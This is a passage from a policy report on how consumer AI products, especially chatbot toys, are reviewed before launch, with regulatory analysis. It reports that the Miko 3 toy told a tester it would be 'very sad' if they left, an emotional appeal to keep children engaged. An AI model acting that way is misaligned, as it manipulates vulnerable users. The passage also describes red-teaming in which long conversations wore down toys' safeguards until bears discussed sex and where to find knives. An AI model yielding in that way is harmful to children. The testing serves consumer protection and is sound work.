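Critics disagreed with Apple about the standard for bringing the summaries back. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No generative model can meet that standard, and neither do human editors. Willison thought a person should review such summaries, which is hard to arrange when each phone generates its own. For news, a simpler solution is to display the original headline, which is already a summary that a journalist wrote and an editor checked.

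Apple said it would restore news summaries in a later update once it had improved them. In the meantime, it put the remaining summaries in italics and warned users that the feature was a beta and might make mistakes. Users could also turn off summaries for a particular app from the lock screen, according to Silicon Republic. The italics help people who know what they mean, but the lock screen option is more useful because someone who has just seen a bad summary can prevent another from that app.

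### Withdrawals within days

Two companies that build frontier models withdrew features much faster in the summer of 2026. Meta launched an image generator in its chatbot on 7 July, with a feature that let people make pictures using public Instagram accounts. By 11 July it had announced it was dropping that feature after privacy complaints, including from a Hollywood union, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Google withdrew an AI feature in Google Earth after one day, as Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

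Both companies control the service as well as the model, so they can stop a feature without waiting for customers to install anything. A chain that rents its ordering system can do the same if its contract provides for it. Withdrawing a feature quickly limits the damage, but it is poor evidence of careful review. A single reviewer at Meta could have pointed out before release that people might object to strangers making pictures from their Instagram accounts. Either nobody did, or the company went ahead anyway.

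### Apple's wait for a new Siri

Apple was slower with Siri, its voice assistant, although rivals already offered capable chatbots. Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, told reporters in June 2026 that the company had scrapped the old version and "rebuilt it from the ground up". *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) also notes that the new Siri uses Google's Gemini models. Apple is therefore a deploying company for this feature.

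Rockwell gave an engineering reason for the delay, which is closer to a quality concern than a safety or legal one, so his explanation is not evidence that a safety reviewer held the product back. The extra time may have allowed more testing, but Apple would have learned little about the new Siri from testing an earlier version built on different models.

Apple released the new Siri on 14 September 2026. *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026) reports that problems remained for users in the EU and China. Problems confined to particular markets are more likely to be legal or commercial than faults in the model.

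The argument for delaying release is stronger for an assistant than for a news summary feature, because an assistant can take actions. If Siri sends a message to the wrong person, an apology may help, but Apple cannot undo the disclosure.

### Mattel and OpenAI

Mattel, the maker of Barbie and Hot Wheels, announced an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and expected to announce a first product that year. It promised "age-appropriate play experiences" with an emphasis on privacy and safety. Mattel would keep full control of the products, according to *Mattel taps OpenAI to help it design toys, other products* (Buckley, 2025), so it would also have the main responsibility for reviewing them.

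In December Mattel confirmed that it would miss its target. "We don't have anything planned for the holiday season," a representative told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025). Mattel gave no explicit reason, but it repeated that the first product would be for "older customers and families" and noted that OpenAI's developer service supported only users aged 13 and over.

Fairplay, a group that campaigns against AI toys, thanked Mattel for having "heard the concerns" of its coalition and asked it to make the delay permanent. Mattel may have been responding to those concerns, or to reports at the time of other companies' AI toys talking about sex. An unfinished product or doubts about sales could also explain the delay, and outsiders could not tell which reason applied.

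Mattel could also afford to wait. It had net sales of $5.35 billion in 2025 without an OpenAI product, whereas a start-up that sells only a talking bear has no other revenue. In prepared remarks to investors in February 2026, chief executive Ynon Kreiz described AI as a way to improve the company's systems and supply chain and did not mention an OpenAI product (Mattel, 2026). Mattel appears not to have launched one by early December 2026.

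California is due to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). This may give Mattel a firmer reason to wait, because a chatbot toy for 13-year-olds would meet the age limit that Mattel described but fall within the pause.

Stephen Padilla, a California state senator who had proposed a four-year moratorium on such toys, wrote to both companies on 29 January 2026. In his letter, which the California State Senate (2026) published, he asked whether a product for "families" meant one that children and adults would use together. An age limit of 13 does not protect a six-year-old who is given the toy. Padilla also asked what safety tests the companies would carry out, and whether regulators could see the product before it went on sale. Neither company appears to have answered in public. Mattel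 could describe its tests and name the person who can stop a launch without revealing what the toy is, which would help parents judge whether the delay was for safety reasons.

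## AI toys, November 2025 to December 2026: when neither vendor, maker nor shop had checked

While Mattel waited, smaller companies were selling talking bears, rockets and robots. These toys work much like the supermarket's assistant, but with a microphone and speaker instead of a screen. The maker's software turns the child's speech into text, sends it to a vendor's model with a system prompt, and reads the reply aloud. The child may be only three, too young to read a warning or recognise a bad answer, so a maker that waits for complaints will hear about few of the toy's failures. Most of what the public knows about these toys comes from outsiders who bought them and talked to them.

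### PIRG's tests of November 2025

The US consumer group PIRG has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), it bought four AI toys for under $200 each. One, a small plastic robot, could not stay online long enough to be tested. The others were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's chatbot; Miko 3, a robot on wheels with a screen; and Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy.

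The researchers asked each toy where to find dangerous objects, raised subjects such as sex and drugs, and told it they had to leave. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and repeated them later in longer conversations, which lasted ten minutes to an hour. No children took part, but the researchers consulted specialists in developmental psychology about their method.

| | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 | Kumma (FoloToy) |
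|---|---|---|---|
| Price and advertised ages | $99, ages 3–12 | $199, ages 5–10 | $99, no ages given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Sex, drugs and violence in long conversations | Kept to clear limits | Remembered too little for a long conversation | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
| When it records | Whenever it is on | After a wake phrase | While someone holds a button |
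| What parents can see | Full transcripts | A summary, with wrong times | Nothing |

No toy did best on everything, so a parent looking for a safe one would have had to decide which risk mattered most. Kumma had by far the worst conversations but the safest microphone. Curio's rocket mostly refused unsuitable questions and gave parents a full record, but it listened all the time and interrupted the researchers' own conversations.

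Several faults had little to do with the model. Miko advertised screen-time limits to parents who paid $14.99 a month. When the researchers set a 30-minute limit, the robot kept running past it because the limit covered only part of the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for over an hour. An employee could have found the first fault by setting the limit and leaving the robot on for half an hour.

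Miko 3 also sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game to a user whose age was set to five. Typing questions to the model would not reveal this error, which is a reason to test toys with speech, preferably recordings of young children.

Other replies would pass a filter. When asked how it would feel if the researcher left, Miko 3 answered that it would be "very sad" because it enjoyed the researcher's company. PIRG worries that such replies keep children playing for longer. It is unknown whether they do, and the report does not establish that Miko intended it. But somebody at the company should decide whether a robot may tell a five-year-old that it will miss her, because general tests of the model will not cover this.

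### Why the bear got worse as it talked

At the start of a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence. Kumma explained briefly that cocaine was a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. A maker that tested its toy for a few minutes might well have been satisfied.

In one longer conversation, the researchers discussed the children's cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date before one of them mentioned "kink". The bear explained the idea, listed several kinds and asked which sounded most fun. In other conversations, some an hour long, it became more explicit and introduced sexual scenarios the researchers had not mentioned.

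OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A likely reason is that the model builds on its own earlier replies, so one frank answer about sex makes the next more likely. PIRG therefore tells parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child.

Miko 3 usually forgot each question before the next one. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked it to name the colour, it gave no answer. Forgetting makes a toy dull to talk to, but it also offers some protection because a conversation has little to build on. Other makers could get much of the same protection by clearing the conversation every ten minutes, but the toy would then lose track of a game and, more seriously, might forget that a child had just mentioned being hurt.

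Kumma was also harder to review because users could change its model on a website. On the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find matches. It gave detailed steps for lighting one when running a model from the French company Mistral. Press accounts such as Combs (2025) describe the match instructions without mentioning the change of model. The bear's answers differ from model to model, so a company that offers three models has to test the toy with each one. OpenAI cannot control what the bear says when it runs on Mistral's model.

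### FoloToy's suspension and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week of the report. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying, "We suspended this developer for violating our policies." *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* reports that FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN the company had withdrawn Kumma and all its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit.

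Kumma was back on sale in December. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension of sales, the audit and the repair therefore took less than seven weeks together. The improvement could have come from a new system prompt, better filters, a different model or some combination of these, and PIRG's retest could not show which.

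The German judges in the Aesthetify case reasoned that a company that easily corrects its chatbot after a complaint could have done so before launch. The same argument applies to FoloToy, though somewhat less strongly, because a maker has to think of testing long conversations. But OpenAI had publicly warned about such conversations three months earlier.

OpenAI told PIRG that it gives companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but it acted against FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings. Monitoring may have missed the problem because the bear's explanations of consent and communication could be acceptable advice for an adult. OpenAI's systems could identify them as a violation only with information that they came from a teddy bear.

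OpenAI could have looked for that information. Futurism's *No Kidding* found several other teddy bears still on sale on Amazon after the suspension whose sellers claimed to use ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. A small company might falsely use a famous name to sell a bear that runs on something else, but the listings would still have given OpenAI an easy list of products to check.

### Common Sense Media's verdict

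In January 2026, the children's media group Common Sense Media assessed the toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. Its *AI Toys* (2026) rates their overall risk "Unacceptable". Carley's *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, including some about drugs, sex and risky activities.

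That figure is higher than PIRG's findings on Miko 3 would suggest, since the robot usually sent difficult questions to a grown-up. The two groups asked different questions. As with any red teaming, the share is not an estimate of how often a child at play would hear something unsuitable.

Besides bad answers, Common Sense Media objected to features that create emotional attachment, the amount of data the toys collect in children's homes, and the toys' unreliability. A toy could therefore fail even if it answered every question about knives perfectly. A maker that disagrees with the standard would have to argue that attachment to a toy is harmless, and there is little long-term evidence either way because the products are so new.

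Common Sense Media's institute for testing AI receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and the group acknowledges that some of its funders make products it tests. It says it alone controls its results. In this case it harshly criticized a type of product that uses such companies' models, so the funding does not seem to have softened its verdict.

### How the vendors' age limits stopped short of the toys

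OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and Perplexity AI has a similar rule for its service. Curio's privacy policy names both companies among those that may receive children's information from its toys. The rocket is advertised for ages 3 to 12, which is entirely below the limit.

The limits, including the minimum age, did not carry over because they are in the terms people accept when they open a ChatGPT account. A toy maker accepts separate terms for developers, and the child never opens an account with OpenAI. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI pointed to its rule that developers must keep minors safe and must not expose them to age-inappropriate content. But OpenAI also confirmed that children under 13 may not use its services, which is hard to reconcile with a toy for three-year-olds that sends their words to one of its models.

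There is a reasonable case for two sets of rules, because a toy maker can build something much narrower than ChatGPT, which covers almost any topic. For example, it could make a bear that only tells stories from an approved list. A vendor that banned every product for children would rule out the good ones too, and PIRG accepts that some educational uses, such as language practice, may be valuable. But the case depends on the maker building the narrower product, and Kumma was close to a general chatbot.

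PIRG then tested what the vendors asked companies that wanted to build toys. In a report published in March 2026, it said it had signed up as a developer under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG took less than 15 minutes on each of three platforms to build a chatbot that simulated a teddy bear.

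The speed is less alarming than it sounds, because students and hobbyists also open developer accounts, most of them will never sell anything, and a simulated bear on a researcher's computer can't harm a child. Still, one extra question at sign-up would be well worth the small effort, especially when the applicant has the word "toy" in its name. If an honest maker answered, the vendor would know which accounts to watch and which guidance to send. A careless company could give Anthropic a false answer, but there would at least be a written record of it.

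Gadget Review adds that BubblePal toys and Miko robots use Google's Gemini even though Google's developer terms forbid products for under-18s. The criticism may be unfair to Miko, because Google has published a customer story about the company on the Google Cloud website, and the ban does not cover Google Cloud. If Miko gets Gemini through Google Cloud, it could be within the rules, while a smaller toy maker offering children the same model through the developer service would be breaking them.

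### The second round of tests, November 2026

A year after its first tests, PIRG tried seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and that their filters again became less reliable as conversations continued. The $120 panda listed ten places to find knives. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, suggested several places to look for a plastic bag and added, "Let's try checking those spots."

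Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even after they had gone on for a long time. This is better evidence of a lasting fix than the retest done within weeks of the scandal.

Alilo had also promised a repair, telling NBC News after PIRG's tests of its bunny in late 2025 that it was carrying out "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". The bunny failed in much the same way eleven months later. FoloToy's "internal safety audit" and Alilo's review sounded equally serious in press statements, and parents could tell them apart only because someone outside both companies bought and tested the toys again.

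Two toys also had privacy failures. Curio's rocket still listened whenever it was on, and so did the Kamomo, a robotic pet from Ropet. The Kamomo also took photos of a researcher while in its "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims prevents new photos.

NBC News ran its own tests that month. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, describes how a plush cat called the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw gave graphic accounts of massacres and defined gang rape. It was advertised as offering "safe roleplay" to children aged three and over. Some of the other toys switched to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple". These faults are minor by comparison, but they suggest that nobody had spent even a few hours testing the finished toys in the language of the country where they were sold.

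In Britain, a toy bunny for toddlers gave sexualised answers. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted it among at least 28 AI toys on sale there with no evidence of safety testing. Three weeks later, 52 MPs and peers called for such toys to be taken off sale until they were proven safe.

### What a few conversations can prove

PIRG's researchers were adults looking for problems, and they acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask about kink as they did. They also describe the replies as a sample, because the toys often answered the same question differently. PIRG gives no failure rate, and its published examples are not enough to calculate one.

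One explicit conversation proves that an AI toy can have one, but a small test that finds nothing wrong proves little. If PIRG had held ten (an invented number) hour-long conversations with Kumma in 2026 and found no problems, up to 26% of such conversations could still go wrong, by the same calculation as for the supermarket's tests. Parents therefore have reason to be cautious about treating Kumma's good result as proof that the bear is safe.

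The findings also vary in seriousness. A toy that mentions plastic bags in the kitchen drawer reveals very little, because most three-year-olds already know where the drawer is. A toy that offers to look for the bags with the child is worse, because it encourages the child to act. The cat's account of a genocide might be suitable in a lesson for 15-year-olds. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) leads with a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The toy should have refused, but the idea came from the tester.

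Some of the results do not depend on sampling or coaxing. A robot either stops after 30 minutes or doesn't, and a camera that takes pictures in a mode meant to prevent them is faulty even if it usually works. The questions about knives and matches were also simple and needed no clever phrasing. The makers would find these results the hardest to explain away, and could most easily have discovered them themselves.

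PIRG and Fairplay campaign against these toys and release their material before Christmas, when it will get the most attention, which is a reason to look for replies and independent tests. The main finding, that some of these toys discuss sex and danger with whoever is speaking, looks secure because FoloToy withdrew its products and NBC's results were broadly similar to PIRG's. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens to real children. Makers that keep transcripts could do so, but only by reading children's conversations. One hundred experts and organisations have asked toy companies to disclose their safety testing, according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*.

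### How the shops responded

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Contixo cat from their websites after NBC contacted them. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, did not reply and was still offering it on 17 November. Four days later, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the products PIRG had flagged. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) makes the broader claim that the same three shops had stopped selling new AI toys, but its examples are the panda and the bunny.

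Removing toys one at a time doesn't stop other sellers from listing them again. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), relying on a report in *The Guardian*, describes a plush bunny that Amazon took down after a campaign group's tests. It was back under a different seller after 48 hours, and Amazon removed it again.

On 23 November, more than 150 groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay, asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys that under-16s were likely to use until independent tests showed the toys were safe (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*, announcement for Fairplay). They also asked for warnings and refunds for families who already owned one. They had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many sellers promoted a toy for three-year-olds while giving its age range as 16 to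 18 elsewhere in the same listing.

Amazon replied that it required sellers to comply with the law, and eBay that it continually evaluated its policies. By 2 December, however, Amazon had removed most AI toys for children, including those of Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. It also said that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", as *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports. Amazon had not mentioned preapproval in its reply to the letter nine days earlier, so this stricter rule was probably new, or Amazon had not been enforcing it.

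eBay had not followed by that date, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. Walmart and Target had acted against particular toys, but neither appears to have announced a rule for the whole category.

The decision must have cost Amazon some sales, since it came in the middle of the Christmas season. Amazon would soon have lost some of those sales anyway, because California's pause on selling these toys begins on 1 January, as KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) notes. A company that can't sell them in its largest state market may find it simpler to stop selling them everywhere.

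### What preapproval could add

A retailer's preapproval is a check before launch that the toy maker does not control. If FoloToy had its own reviewers, they worked for a company that needed to sell bears. Amazon sells millions of other things, so it loses almost nothing by rejecting one bear. It can also require test results, which OpenAI and Google apparently did not do when a toy company signed up. The rule also puts the work on the brand, so a seller whose toy Amazon has removed should not be able to return two days later under another name.

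Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that it was unclear how Amazon's approval would work, and that a few AI toys had already "slipped through the cracks". Amazon has not said whether it will test the toys itself, pay a laboratory to do it or accept the maker's word. The statement refers to brands, and if approval covers a brand rather than each toy, a company could get it with a cautious storytelling bear and then sell a much more talkative one.

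An AI toy can also change after it has been approved. When a vendor retires a model or the maker edits the system prompt, every toy already sold may begin to answer differently. A laboratory that tests a doll for lead can assume that next month's dolls from the same factory will be similar, but an approval of an AI toy would need to name the model and the prompt, and lapse when either changes. Amazon would then have to either rely on the maker to report the change or buy the toys again at intervals, as PIRG does.

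To hold 20 hour-long test conversations with each of the 50 toys that the campaigners counted, Amazon would need 1,000 hours in total, or about eight weeks for a team the size of the supermarket's. Twenty conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. To lower that limit to below 1%, testers would need about 300 conversations per toy, or 15,000 hours for all 50. Software could hold many of these conversations by playing recorded questions to the toy and checking its answers, but it would sometimes miss a reply that a parent would find disturbing.

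Fifty may also be too low. In March 2026 a group of senators told the FTC that searching for "AI toys" on Amazon produced over 2,000 results (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Many were probably duplicates or toys without a chatbot, but someone has to look at a listing to find out. Sellers may also try to avoid the rule by describing a toy as suitable for ages 16 and over. Amazon still sells AI companions for adults, and some of the toys in question already carried an adult age range beside a picture of a small child.

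Preapproval does not affect toys that families already own. Amazon cannot switch those toys off, but the maker can, and so can the model vendor by closing the maker's account. A child may then lose, without explanation, a toy that called itself her best friend. The campaigners asked for warnings and refunds for these families, but Amazon did not respond to that request in its published statement.

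In Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), other advocates call on states to ban the toys rather than leave the decision to companies. They have a point that company rules may not last, since Amazon introduced its rule in a few days and could drop it as quickly. But few legislatures can act within days of a bad test, as Walmart, Target and Macy's did with the cat.

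## What the law requires before launch, 2025 to 2026

Laws take longer to make than Amazon's rules, but they are harder to withdraw and also cover products that aren't sold in shops. Most of the law in the earlier cases made a company pay after its chatbot had misled someone. A smaller body of law sets conditions that a company must meet before launch. The main recent additions are the EU's AI Act and California's law on companion chatbots, which add to the older duty to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

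### Provider or deployer under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A supermarket that builds a shopping assistant on Google's model and offers it under the supermarket's name is therefore normally a provider, even though it didn't build the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reaches the same conclusion about a company that puts a vendor's model into a customer chatbot under its own brand.

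The definition of a provider also covers companies that have a system developed for them. Aesthetify, whose contractor built the chatbot that invented specialist titles for its doctors, would probably count as a provider. A car dealer that installs a supplier's standard chatbot under the supplier's name is more likely to be a deployer. Only providers have to make sure customers know they are talking to AI. Deployers' transparency duties cover deepfakes, some published text, and systems that read people's emotions or sort them by physical traits.

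### The notice that became compulsory in August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design a chatbot so that people learn it is AI by the time of their first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, treat one prominent notice at the start as enough for most products. They do not accept a line in the terms and conditions, calling the bot an "assistant", or stating that "services on this website use AI" as sufficient notice. A support bot that signs its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would now need a clear label for customers in the EU.

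The notice must suit the people likely to use the product, including children if the general public can use it. A company can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission rules out this exception for products open to children and other vulnerable people. It also expects periodic reminders for these users and in areas such as health advice and complaints. An assistant that can place orders should identify itself as AI again when it asks the customer to authorise one.

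These rules also affect staged releases. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real conditions, so a supermarket that tries its assistant on 500 shoppers will probably need the notice from the first day. A trial limited to trained staff who know they are using AI would probably fall under the exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) notes that they may rely on marking by their suppliers but remain responsible for compliance. A supermarket therefore needs to ask its vendor whether the replies carry a mark, and check that its own software doesn't remove it. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement.

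A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A retailer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a toy start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authorities.

The Act's most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs and arrange human oversight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of these rules were due to apply (Cooley, 2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and screening job applicants, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. An ordinary shopping assistant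 is not among these uses, so the delay hardly affects it. The same law banned systems designed to produce sexual images of people without their consent, a ban that companies adding an image generator need to consider.

For most consumer chatbots, the EU AI Act requires a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a mark on AI-generated content. It also forbids some harmful practices, such as exploiting a child's vulnerability. It lets companies decide how to organise safety review. The European Commission tells businesses in its list of common questions that the Act "does not require any particular internal governance within the company".

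### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to people in California. For My AI, that would be Snap, not the model's vendor.

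A bot that a business uses "only for customer service" is exempt, and so are some video game characters and smart speakers. A retailer's assistant that finds products and answers questions about refunds is exempt, but because of the word "only", it might lose the exemption if it also has a name and a personality, remembers a customer's divorce, and asks how she is feeling. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may apply to chatbots that were not designed purely for social use.

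SB 243 comes close to setting a condition for launch. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of either, and the operator must publish details of it on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

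The clause on sexual content applies only to explicit images and to replies that directly tell a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Kumma's spoken explanations of sexual practices might not have violated it.

Some of SB 243's duties to minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company can avoid them by never asking for users' ages. The law still requires every operator to warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The European rules on notices, by contrast, apply whenever children are reasonably likely to use the product.

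An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and report how often their chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to a later analysis, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some of its support because of this change and the new exemptions. The final law requires operators to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because it rises both when more users are in distress and when the chatbot gets better at detecting distress. A count of how often the chatbot brought up suicide would have been much closer to a failure rate.

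Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 500 users each proved one violation, the operator would owe at least $500,000. That gives companies a stronger reason to prepare than damages like those Air Canada paid, although each user would have to show an injury.

### Other states

According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Not all are in force. The Oregon and Washington laws start on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. California's pause on sales of AI chatbot toys starts the same day.

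The laws are similar but differ in detail. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that some states require a reminder every three hours for minors, others require one every hour, and some also require reminders for adults. A company can handle this by sending all users reminders on the most frequent schedule. The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover, which is harder to handle because the company has to check its product against each definition.

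More rules may follow. Hawaii's legislature had sent a chatbot bill to the governor by mid-2026, while Arizona's governor had vetoed one. In California, Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, addressed sexual content again in another bill, SB 300. The industry group TechNet is among its opponents, according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

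### What the FTC asked seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (FTC, 2025). These were the most probing official questions about safety review, but the order did not require the companies to do any. Most of the seven build models, while Snap released My AI on another company's model. The vote was 3–0, and the chairman by then was Andrew Ferguson, who had objected to the earlier referral of Snap.

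The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer, in a report that one of its officials had to swear to. The questions go back to January 2022, so Snap's answers should cover the launch of My AI. On the work before release, the FTC asked for:

- the model behind each product, and whether a third party built it
- how the company tested and red-teamed the product, and whether it did so differently for different ages
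- the measurements and thresholds that decided whether a version was ready
- every protective measure that the company considered, and why it rejected any of them
- the job titles and qualifications of the people who did the assessment
- the job title of whoever approved the release

The companies had to answer the assessment questions again for each materially different update. The FTC also asked how they found problems after release, including whether they used people or software to do so, and which fixes they tried or removed. It requested the number and titles of employees who worked on safety, ethics and testing. Companies seldom disclose such details about the staff, expertise and authority behind their reviews.

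As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from its 2025 orders. It issued them under a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and it may report confidential answers only in aggregate or anonymous form. One recipient, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October. CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) that the FTC is also investigating those companies, but nothing public connects that investigation with the orders.

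### One assistant in three places

Suppose the supermarket opens its shopping assistant to customers aged 13 and over in the UK, the EU and California. It remembers allergies and past orders, and the marketing team has given it a name and a cheerful personality. The company's lawyers decide to treat it as a companion chatbot in California, to be safe. Under data protection law, the AI Act and SB 243, its main duties would be:

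| | UK | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess before launch | A DPIA, including the risks to teenagers; the ICO's standards for services that children use | A DPIA under the EU's own data law; whether the company is a provider; whether the system is banned or high-risk | Whether the bot is a companion chatbot; how it will prevent self-harm content |
| Tell users | What happens to their data, in words a teenager can follow | The same, and that the assistant is AI, with reminders for teenagers | That it is AI and may not suit some minors; a reminder every three hours for known minors |
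| Keep on file | The DPIA, with updates when the risks change | The DPIA; evidence that the notices and marks work | The self-harm protocol, with details online; a count of crisis referrals for reports from July 2027 |
| Involve an authority first | Only if a high risk remains | Only if a high risk remains | No |

If the supermarket gave the assistant a plainer personality and limited it to products and orders, most of the requirements in the California column would no longer apply. This would also reduce the risk of a lonely teenager becoming attached to the assistant, and it may cost less than any other safety measure available.

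The company could complete everything in the table without running a single test conversation about nuts. A DPIA should cover the risks of using allergy data, and a conscientious team would test for them, but the law does not specify how. None of these rules sets a number of tests, a maximum failure rate or a minimum time for review. They also do not require that someone outside the product team have the power to stop the launch. When the vendor replaces the model, the company must update its DPIA if the risks have changed, but the company itself decides whether they have.

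Legislators could have required a fixed number of tests, such as 300 realistic conversations about self-harm without a failure, which would suggest a failure rate below about 1%. At ten minutes each, these conversations would take 50 hours, longer than the supermarket's whole review. But a fixed number would be too low for a talking bear and too high for a bot that gives shop opening times, and developers could adjust the product until it passed. Requiring companies to choose a number and justify it in writing would let them match the number to the product, but developers could still adjust the product until it passed.

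### Real review or paperwork

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that companies can easily withdraw voluntary promises, but would have to run the tests if the law made them show their results. It cites Common Sense Media's finding in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. It argues that OpenAI could probably have caught this problem if the law had required an assessment.

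That may be right, but the example also shows the limits of written duties. By then, California had for nine months required companion chatbots to have a protocol for such conversations. It is debatable whether ChatGPT counts as one, but if it does, the duty to have a protocol did not ensure that the protocol worked. Snap's DPIAs support both sides. Because the law required them, the ICO could demand and criticise them, but it took an investigation to improve them.

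Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose favours parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Companies could solve part of the problem by sending reminders in every state as often as the most demanding law requires, but a small company would still have to pay for a review of 11 laws.

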